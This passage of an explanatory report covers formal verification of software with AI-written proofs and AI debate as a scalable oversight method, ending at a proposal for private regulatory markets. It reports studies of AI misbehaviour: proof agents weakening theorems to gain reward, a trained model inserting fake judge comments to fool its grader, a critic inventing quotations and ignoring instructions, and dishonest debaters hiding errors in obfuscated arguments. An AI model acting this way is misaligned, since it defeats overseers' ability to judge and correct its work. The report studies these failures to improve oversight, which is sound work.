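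Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and the new program thesis of May 2026 adds a political reason. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time, so the program would try to make society more resilient instead. It is starting with cybersecurity, where it funds some teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs and others to attack it. It hopes to move on to hardware, energy, transport, medical devices and scientific models before it ends in late 2027.

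Nobody had yet put a frontier model behind a working gatekeeper of this kind, so ARIA's retreat does not show that guaranteed safe AI fails in practice. It is better evidence that coordination is difficult. The gatekeeper plan needed developers and governments to accept a common restriction, while verified software is useful to anyone who installs it. ARIA kept the part that one organization can use alone. It has not abandoned the theory, since its list of funded projects still includes active work on certifying AI agents.

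### Proving the software around AI

Engineers had been verifying software for years before AI could help. One example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what other programs can reach. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C and a proof that the code exactly matches its specification for every input. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on tools, and is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C. Another example is CompCert, a compiler, which translates source code into machine code and has a proof that the translation preserves the code's meaning. Its 2009 version took about three person-years, and its developers have put in several more since.

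The seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler both behaved as proved. In a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even aboard a manned helicopter. When researchers tested C compilers with random programs in 2011, they found errors in an unverified part of CompCert but none in its verified optimization stages. Errors in the theory are therefore a poor explanation for the limited use of formal verification in software.

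Amazon Web Services, the cloud provider, has used formal methods on core services since 2011 despite their high cost. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) describes how Amazon now proves critical code correct with Verus, a tool that automatically checks programs against a mathematical specification. The verified code includes key parts of the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps customers' virtual machines separate from each other. A leak between customers would damage Amazon's whole cloud business, so the company captures much of the benefit of preventing one, and its *B* in the inequality is large enough to justify a high *C*.

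The US defense department has also taken formal methods beyond pilots. In *Provable Security*, a presentation on the department's draft strategy, Shull (2026) counts over 20 transfers from DARPA into military acquisition programs.

The same kind of proof could protect the computers that run AI models. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes Keystone, an ARIA-funded project to build a verified inference server, the software that passes users' requests to a language model and returns the answers. Many customers share one graphics processor, so a fault could expose one customer's queries to another or take the service down for everybody. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, from the US research institute RAND, recommends formal methods for the most sensitive components of data centers intended for national security and emergencies. In 2026, RAND also surveyed experts on whether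 formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a discussion page about the survey.

*High Voltage*, from the formal methods company Galois, describes a smaller test with links to RAND's AI security center. Galois is trying to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel with AI help. The code performs the opening exchange of WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted connections. If the attempt fails, Galois plans to document exactly where the tools or the AI fell short.

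Even a complete proof that the server software is correct would not show that the model's answers are safe. A verified server can keep a conversation private and still deliver a dangerous answer.

### The fall in the price of proofs

For decades, writing a proof that a computer could check took far longer than writing one for people, because a checker accepts no skipped steps. AI models began to help before they could manage whole projects. When Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that the agent could complete many complex steps by itself but still needed an expert to manage the project.

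By the fall of 2026, AI agents were also doing much of the project management. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. Members of a community project had been working on the task since 2024 and expected to need years. The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, over five times the size of the main library they built on, and generated about six billion output tokens (word fragments). Humans gave only occasional mathematical instructions, such as which theorem to prioritize.

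Organization mattered as well as skill. In early attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform that mapped which theorems depended on which others, so that each agent could choose a useful next step. In a smaller experiment, three consumer subscriptions were enough to formalize a well-known theorem about sums of three primes in three days, which suggests that such work is no longer only for large companies.

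In October, the company Axiom Math finished a still larger project, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of symmetry, and the original proof, by about 100 mathematicians, fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument and had to prove that part another way, as they explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

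Mathematics is a favorable case because the theorem is the specification, and mathematicians have already agreed on it. Existing software is messier, so Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) offers a more direct measure. It describes how Anthropic, working with the company Theorem, had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) notes that formal verification had been too expensive for almost everyone.

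The libraries already had fuzzing tests, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the researchers converted these tests automatically into specifications, so they did not have to write a new one for each library. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a failure. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading data files.

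A typical program in this set had 18,000 machine instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. That is not obviously more concise than seL4's 23 lines of proof per line of C, and the seL4 proof established much more than the absence of crashes. AI has made each line so easy to produce that the length of proofs matters much less, even though they have not become shorter.

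### Why a checker cannot catch a wrong specification

A proof checker verifies only that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, point out that this does not establish whether the mathematical model matches the real program or whether the specification describes what people want. The checker has nothing to compare the specification with, because the intention exists only in someone's head or in an informal document.

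In one study, an AI tool for translating mathematics into Lean received the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The tool restated the claim with *x* as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false claim became a provable theorem. The study found such silent changes in all the specialized translation tools it tested, and the tools that were best at translating true statements made them most often.

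Formal descriptions of real software go wrong in a similar way. When researchers asked Claude to describe how the database etcd keeps copies of its data consistent, it mostly reproduced the textbook algorithm that etcd is based on. The description passed every check but bore little resemblance to etcd's code. Across frontier AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100 percent for correct syntax but about 46 percent for agreement with the program.

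An AI agent rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem until it is easy to prove, which is a form of reward hacking. Dalrymple expects a proof checker to be harder to game than ordinary tests because a proof must cover all cases. This holds as long as someone other than the agent chooses the theorem statement. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a separate program confirmed that the statement Claude had proved matched the one in the standard library. Most software has no such reference statement, as Mike Dodds of Galois notes in his essay *Specifications Don't Exist*.

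The assumptions beneath a proof can fail too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified. One main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. A Claude agent looked for faults without being told that the code was verified. After more than 105 million test runs, it had found no memory errors in the program's own code.

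It did find two bugs outside the proofs. A 156-byte file falsely labelled as containing several exabytes of data crashed the archive reader, which nobody had verified. The same trick exposed a flaw in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. The runtime adds 24 to the requested amount of memory. If the request is close to the largest number the computer can store, the sum wraps around to 23, just as 290 became 34 in the payment routine, and the program then writes far more data than the allocated space can hold. Every version of Lean 4 had the bug at the time.

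Engineers can narrow these gaps. They can translate code into mathematics using fixed rules rather than an AI model's interpretation, or run the mathematical model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results. They can also verify the machine code itself, which removes the need to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents such a proof about a complete program as it runs on Linux. None of these techniques establishes whether the specification is the right one. People still have to read it, and ARIA's program includes tools that would help by pointing out edge cases and hidden assumptions.

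### Whether cheaper proofs led to wider use

Now that proofs are cheaper to produce, the cost explanation can be tested. If the labor of proving was the main obstacle to verified software, use of such software should now be rising quickly.

Activity in formal verification has increased much. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists recent announcements, including those of a startup that wants to prove AI-written software correct and another that is formalizing the language of Nvidia's chips so that it can verify the low-level programs on which AI models run. Frontier developers have also begun to use formal methods on their own products. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had a Claude model formalize one of Anthropic's toolkits and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts.

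In that last case, Cherny got repairs to the code but no guarantee that the toolkit is correct, and this is the form in which the method is spreading fastest. The same is partly true of the 123 libraries. Their proofs apply to code compiled for RISC-V, a chip design that Leip describes as much less common in practice than x86. Most users of the libraries therefore don't run the verified version, although they benefit when maintainers fix the bugs. On the scale of uptake, AI-written proofs of existing software are a large pilot. Older verified software is in working use in a few places where failure is very expensive, such as Amazon's cloud.

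It is too early to judge, because most of these results are only a few months old and companies replace critical software slowly. Still, the test already suggests that the cost of verification includes writing the specification, fitting the tools into daily development and updating the proof after each change, as well as writing the proof in the first place. If proof-writing made up 80 percent of the total, to use an invented figure, and became a hundred times cheaper while nothing else changed, about 21 percent of the original cost would remain. Anthropic's library project got as far as it did partly because its specification, "never crash", suits almost any program, and the tests that expressed it already existed.

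Demand is the other constraint. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists missing tools and high costs as barriers, but adds that people may not adopt verified code even once it exists. AI will help less with that barrier. The switch to safer file formats for AI models has also been slow, although they are free to download. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* singles out closed products, such as industrial control systems and the software of small banks and hospitals, whose makers have too little incentive to secure them. Cheaper proofs lower *C* for these companies, but if *D* is close to zero, even a small cost may be too much.

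Shull's list of obstacles in the US defense department is similar. It includes a shortage of experts, the difficulty of combining verification with ordinary development, and a lack of policies that reward it. Cost appears on the list only as a misconception, the belief that formal methods are always prohibitively slow and expensive. The department assessed one real acquisition in 2025 and found benefits for cost, quality and schedule. This is weak evidence, since it is a single assessment from an office charged with promoting the technique. But buyers who believe that formal methods are prohibitively expensive will avoid them even if that belief is false.

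As a remedy, the department proposes five increasingly demanding levels. The lowest requires only an automatically extracted description of the system's architecture from a contractor. The third requires a certificate of memory safety, which rules out a common class of bugs, and the highest requires full proofs of correctness and security against a stated threat. These levels would lower the cost of starting and, if the department wrote them into contracts, also create some demand.

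The test gives a clearer answer for guaranteed safe AI. ARIA gave up on gatekeepers for frontier models just as proofs were becoming easier to produce, and it expected them to become easier still, so the difficulty of proving theorems cannot have been what stopped the plan. The plan lacked an agreement that would bind rival developers. It also lacked a specification of harm for a system that will discuss any topic, and when nobody can specify a good answer in advance, someone has to judge each answer individually.

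## Debate between AI systems

RLHF becomes unreliable when the raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing but wrong one. Scalable oversight is research on how a weaker supervisor can judge the work of a stronger AI system, and debate is one of its main proposals.

Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all worked on debate, and it has a more developed theory than most AI safety mechanisms. Yet the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking dates from August 2026.

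### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the following game while working at OpenAI:

1. Two AI systems see the same question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that said the most useful true thing.
4. The winner earns a reward at the loser's expense, and both systems train on the results.

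Debate is a training method, so developers do not have to run a debate each time a user asks a question. They can also save human time by training a reward model to predict the judges' verdicts, as in RLHF.

In the paper's example, two AI systems debate where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. A judge who stopped here would choose Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. The judge does not have to think of the passport or compare every possible destination. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, Alice would lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

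Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to make each new statement fit all the facts, while the opponent only has to find one that doesn't fit. Irving and colleagues played an informal version in which two people saw a photo of a cat and a third person, who could not see it, had to decide whether it showed a cat or a dog. The honest player might say that the cat's green eye is at the center of a certain small rectangle. The liar might answer that the green is a blade of grass. If so, there should also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and the honest player can reveal a pixel to prove there isn't. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test in each setting and do not prove it for human judges.

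### Why a weak judge can settle hard questions

The paper's proof replaces the human judge with an idealized one, a computer program that runs in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows like a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Working alone, this judge can answer only fairly easy questions. If an AI system shows it a solution, it can also confirm answers that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a completed sudoku. If two perfect players debate in front of it, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe. These problems include perfect play in board games of limited length and counting enormous collections of things.

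For example, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Alice must then say how many of the seven are in each half of the range, and Bob chooses which half to dispute.

| Round | Alice's claim | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 primes in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 2 | 1 prime in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
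| 3 | 1 prime in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 4 | 14 is not prime, 15 is prime | Neither is prime | 15 |

In each round, the judge checks that Alice's numbers add up. At the end, the judge checks that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false half to choose. Each round halves the range, so a debate about the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits, needs 100 rounds and one final check.

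Irving and colleagues called this result an analogy, because real AI systems do not play perfectly and people do not judge as reliably as a program would. They worried that judges might simply keep their prior beliefs or fail to follow the argument.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half was false, but a real system may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that dishonest debaters could exploit this when people debated physics questions in front of human judges.

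Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. The dishonest argument that it has no factors goes as follows:

1. The dishonest debater divides the claim in two: RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number *X*, and none above it.
2. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false. Reliably knowing which one would amount to factoring the number.
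3. The honest debater can therefore say only that there is an error somewhere. Whichever statement the debate pursues, the dishonest debater divides it again, and the same thing happens.
4. The debate ends at a tiny claim, such as that one particular number is not a factor. This is almost certainly true, so the judge sides with the liar.

The judge can't reject every argument alleged to contain a hidden error, because a dishonest debater can make the same allegation about a long, correct proof. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 percent chance of finding the false step, and otherwise can't tell the argument from a sound one.

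Barnes and Christiano did not think the RSA example would fool a careful judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. But in the physics debates, the honest and dishonest arguments looked alike. Barnes and Christiano also found a general method that a dishonest debater could use. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if that answer is wrong, argues for the claim, and repeats the process. Before long, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false claims to support almost any conclusion.

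The researchers had already found remedies for several other tricks. If a debater kept changing the meaning of an ambiguous statement, for instance, the opponent could question a copy of that debater saved when it made the statement. The copy did not know what had been said since. They had no remedy for obfuscated arguments. They concluded that the hope raised by the PSPACE result had been "overly optimistic", and that a judge could trust an argument only if it was short enough to search for errors or robust enough to survive a few errors.

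### Repairs to the theory

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presented a protocol in which the honest debater can win without unlimited computing power, but the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For a large piece of software, they would have to document how and why every part works. This gives up the main attraction of debate, which is that the judge looks at only one small point.

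*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduced a protocol that keeps this attraction. One debater, Alice (the prover), divides the claim into subclaims. The other, Bob (the estimator), gives each subclaim a probability of being true, but does not have to find the error. Alice then chooses a subclaim and states whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. Bob wins if Alice cannot reliably find a wrong probability.

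In the RSA example, Bob might give both of the dishonest debater's statements a probability of 50 percent. Alice does not know which statement is false either, so she cannot tell which probability to attack. Her ignorance now helps Bob instead of the dishonest debater, as it did under the old rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find suitable probabilities using not much more computation than Alice.

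However, low probabilities can also defeat a correct argument, so the protocol guarantees that an honest prover wins only under a condition called stability, which requires that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims not have a large effect on the main claim. A conclusion that depends on 100 independent subclaims all being true fails this condition. If each subclaim has a probability of 99.9 percent, the conclusion has a probability of about 90 percent, but if each has 99 percent, it drops to 37 percent. No human judge can reliably tell 99 percent from 99.9 percent. The prover needs only one stable way of dividing the claim, but some true claims may not have any, and the protocol rejects those. This makes debate less useful but not less safe, because an honest estimator still defeats false arguments on average.

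The theory was still unfinished in 2025. The July 2026 version of the paper discloses that an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three of the coauthors found and fixed the error and, with Brown-Cohen, have since designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and will find an error about a quarter of the time. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn it, and Bob would have to check all 50. Bob can then object that the argument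 is too sensitive to error, and Alice loses.

The saving grows when each subclaim rests on a further vote of the same kind. Three levels produce about 970,000 claims at the bottom. If there is a lie, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim by sampling, so about 190 repetitions would catch it with 95 percent probability. Honesty is each side's best strategy in this protocol, whatever the other side does. This guarantee holds for every question, while the earlier one held only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better without further assumptions about how human judgment works.

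### What the proofs ask of the judge

Human time is expensive, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose an answer comes from a calculation with about a million (2²⁰) simple logical steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one whose result does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads 20 bits (yes-or-no digits) to see where Bob is pointing and three more for the step itself, or 23 in total. For a calculation with *s* steps, the number is at most

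log₂(*s*) + 3

so doubling the length of the calculation adds one bit. This counts what a judge reads, and says nothing about how hard it is to understand. The proof also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which sets aside the problem of obfuscated arguments.

The judge in such a proof never makes a mistake. Real judges have biases, and an AI system can learn to exploit them during training, which researchers call judge hacking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Voudouris and colleagues showed in 2026 that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. A jury of different judges might reduce the risk, unless they share the same biases.

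A debater can usually choose among several accurate ways to win an argument. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) models a debater that makes this choice for a hidden purpose. For example, a system that recommends the right medicine could support its advice with whichever true statements also favor one manufacturer. In the model, a small enough slant does not affect who wins, but the information it conveys can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Honest debaters do not lose in this model, but a rule that rewards only correct verdicts does not control what else a judge may take from the debate.

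### Experiments before 2026

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, and one argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels to a judge program that saw nothing else. The judge identified 59.4 percent of the digits from six random pixels and 88.9 percent from six pixels chosen by the debaters. This test favored debate because the programs could choose misleading pixels but could not misreport them.

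Debates in ordinary language did worse at first. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not make people significantly more accurate at answering hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4. In 2024, Khan and colleagues got good results from AI debaters with the same kind of hidden text, and found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate.

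Hiding a text from the judge may make debate look better than it is, because a debater can raise accuracy by quoting a fact the judge lacks, even if nobody has reasoned better. In scalable oversight, the harder case is a judge who can see everything and still can't tell whether the answer is right. Another team, led by Kenton, tested debate without hidden information in 2024 and got mixed results, with debate not consistently beating asking the judge directly.

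*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain some of this inconsistency. The study tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming and logic problems, with nothing hidden from the judge. The stronger model proposed a solution, a second copy of it acted as critic by agreeing or disagreeing, and the weaker model judged the solution. On three pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its own solution unopposed. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. On the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

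The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's statements instead of just summarizing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the three that benefited were also the most capable. The judges did just as well when the researchers removed all the rebuttals. On these tasks, nearly all the benefit came from a single critique, although the theory depends on many rounds.

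### Training against a weaker judge

All of these language experiments used debate to help a judge, but the 2018 proposal was about training. Some researchers had trained debaters before 2026, mostly to see whether judges became more accurate. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether debate could prevent reward hacking during training.

They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and could solve about 67 percent of the problems by itself. The problems had known answers, but the researchers used these only to measure what was happening. They compared three ways of rewarding the model:

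- **Judge alone.** The model, as Alice, writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is right.
- **Debate.** The same model, as Bob, also writes a critique, and the judge reads both. The judge votes eight times. If six votes go to Alice, Alice earns 0.75 and Bob 0.25.
- **True answers.** A program compares Alice's final answer with the known one. This shows roughly the best result the model could achieve.

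With the judge alone, rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. Alice had learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of solutions contained such comments. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With debate, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

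| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Debate | 74.74% |
| True answers | 77.30% |

Debate therefore closed 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

The gain at the peak is only about two percentage points. The comparison uses three training runs with the judge alone, four with debate and one with true answers, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty. The more useful result is that accuracy did not collapse afterwards. On a task without known answers, nobody can see when accuracy has peaked, so a developer could easily train a model well past the peak.

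Debate also took more training steps to reach its peak, for two reasons. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each step, to a quarter. Only about half of each batch of examples trained Alice to solve problems, because the rest trained Bob to criticize. The software was also more complicated.

Keeping the game fair was the hardest part. In early experiments without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and soon won almost every time because the judge was biased toward long texts. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but also prevented Bob from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate with current models leads to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

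The researchers told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode this instruction, and by late in training Bob rarely conceded. Bob sometimes identified real gaps in the reasoning and sometimes quibbled over the wording of the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning, Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the question. Adding a rebuttal by Alice restored most of the lost accuracy, which supports the idea that further rounds can compensate for a weak judge. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, rewards overrode that instruction too, and Alice soon learned to solve the problems.

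In a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy also rose, but the critic learned to mislead the judge and reward hacking got worse, according to Kenton and colleagues. The problems in that experiment were easier, and the model could already solve most of them before training. The evidence that debate helps in training therefore comes mainly from one successful study, in a field where answers are either right or wrong.

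### Human judges and AI judges

Carro and colleagues studied the judges of AI debates. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another for the false one, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after the debate. The experiments with people had 507 participants in total, about half of whom began with a false general belief about the topic.

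People chose correctly 41.3 percent of the time before the debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. With a single adviser instead of a debate, their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could be due to chance. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final score is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to the confident ones produced the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

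AI judges did not consistently benefit from debate. Carro and colleagues tested five commercial models and three small open ones without first giving them a belief about the topic. The table shows the commercial models and one open model, Gemma-3-4B. Accuracy also fell for the other two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but not significantly.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
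|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The commercial models still finished well ahead of the people. They probably knew many of the facts from their training, so they could learn little from a debate and might be confused by it. In another test, the researchers instructed the models to begin with a true or false belief, which brought their initial accuracy close to 50 percent. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro by ten percentage points and of GPT-4o by seven, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. In panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, copies in a correct minority gave up the correct view more often than copies in a mistaken minority adopted it. Panels of different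 models showed the opposite pattern.

These results are compatible with those of Kenton and colleagues. Carro and colleagues measured whether one debate between untrained debaters corrects a judge's belief, while the Google DeepMind experiment measured whether a model can learn to fool a judge. But the two studies disagree about who should judge. Training a model takes far more verdicts than people can give, so in practice an AI judge or a reward model has to give most of them. Carro and colleagues found debate least reliable with AI judges.

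### Use by developers

OpenAI worked on debate early. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a team there that spent the second half of 2019 working on ways for non-experts to get correct answers from experts. The main agenda in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk by the researcher Sam Bowman, is human-moderated debate between AI systems, and Bowman credits a collaborator at Anthropic with helping to write it up. Google DeepMind has contributed to most of the recent theory and to the training experiment.

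None of these works reports that a company used debate to train a model it released. Kenton and colleagues present their experiment as research and call it "an encouraging early step". Elasky and colleagues report that developers rely substantially on labels from human experts and ratings from other models for tasks that a program cannot check, such as creative writing or designing scientific experiments.

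Developers may use debate without reporting it, since they keep much of their training secret. Even the Google DeepMind paper's training algorithm and mathematics problems are unpublished. A system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks, may also omit a method the developer used. But if debate had long been routine at Google DeepMind, its researchers would hardly have described a first demonstration in August 2026 as an open question about feasibility. The public evidence suggests that debate has reached the pilot stage.

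A method closely related to debate has gone further toward adoption. Li and colleagues note that large-scale training for mathematical reasoning has used one model to criticize a proof and another to criticize the criticism. Earlier studies found that critiques written by models help people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes invent problems. Since Elasky and colleagues got most of debate's benefit from one critique, developers may adopt critics without ever adopting full debate.

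### Why debate is still a pilot

A company can train its own model through debate without an agreement with its rivals, and it would gain from doing so if this made its product more accurate. The coordination problem that stopped the plan for gatekeepers around frontier models therefore explains very little about why debate has not been adopted.

The theory had serious gaps. From 2020 until 2025, nobody knew how to handle obfuscated arguments while preserving the efficiency of the original idea, and the main theorem of the 2025 solution then needed repair. But developers adopted RLHF without any proof that human ratings lead to true answers, so a missing theorem does not normally stop them from using a method that works. The gaps probably influenced researchers more than developers. After finding the obfuscated arguments problem, Barnes and Christiano turned to other ways of trusting what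 a model has learned.

The lateness of the evidence better explains why debate has not been adopted. In 2018, AI systems could not hold a conversation well enough to debate, so the first experiment used pixels instead of conversation. In 2023, GPT-4 was still too weak a debater to help human judges. By contrast, researchers could demonstrate RLHF on simple simulated robots and then on short texts, and customers noticed the difference it made. The first strong result for training with debate is less than four months old, so even a good method would probably not have been adopted by December 2026.

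The known gain from debate is two percentage points of accuracy in mathematics, which is small for a method that slows training and requires a carefully balanced game. Developers can do better on those problems by checking answers directly, which reached 77.3 percent accuracy in the same experiment.

Checkable rewards are the strongest alternative to debate. They suit programming and mathematics, and Li and colleagues describe them as one of the main causes of recent progress in AI. Debate is unnecessary where such rewards exist. It could be valuable for tasks that lack them, such as open-ended research or advice that depends on values, but researchers have no simple way to measure whether it works there. Debate is therefore hardest to measure where it could be most useful, whereas content filters and RLHF spread partly because their results were quick to measure.

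An experiment on such tasks, with experts slowly establishing the right answers afterwards, would help show which of these explanations is right. If debate succeeded and developers soon adopted it, the obstacle would have been a lack of evidence. If it succeeded and they still preferred ratings from a single model, cost would be the more likely reason. Debate could also fail, because persuasive arguments may be harder to tell from sound ones when a question has no agreed answer. Developers would then have been right not to adopt it, at least in its present form.

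## Private regulators, liability and insurance

Formal verification and debate are methods developers can apply to their own systems. Regulatory markets, liability and insurance would change what developers gain or lose by being careful. A regulatory market would require them to buy oversight from a licensed private company. Liability law would make them pay for the harm they cause, and insurers would charge them more for taking greater risks. In the inequality from the first section, all three raise *D*, the reward for adopting a safety mechanism or the penalty for going without one.

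### How a regulatory market would work

Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield released their proposal in December 2019. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, argued that governments can't attract enough money and engineers to regulate AI well. In 2017, Alphabet spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. AI companies have the engineers, but if they regulate themselves, the public has no say in the goals. The proposed scheme divides the work:

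1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private companies and nonprofits invent ways to achieve it and apply for licenses. One might analyze driving data for signs of danger, for example.
3. Every developer must buy oversight from one of these private regulators, but can choose which one and can switch. The regulator can set requirements, inspect and impose fines.
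4. The government checks the results among each regulator's clients, and suspends or revokes the licenses of regulators that miss the target.

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, apply the scheme to biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which frontier developers must hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A group of experts would license companies whose tests give high confidence that a model won't help terrorists make certain toxins. The experts would use their own judgment at first and might add specific metrics later.

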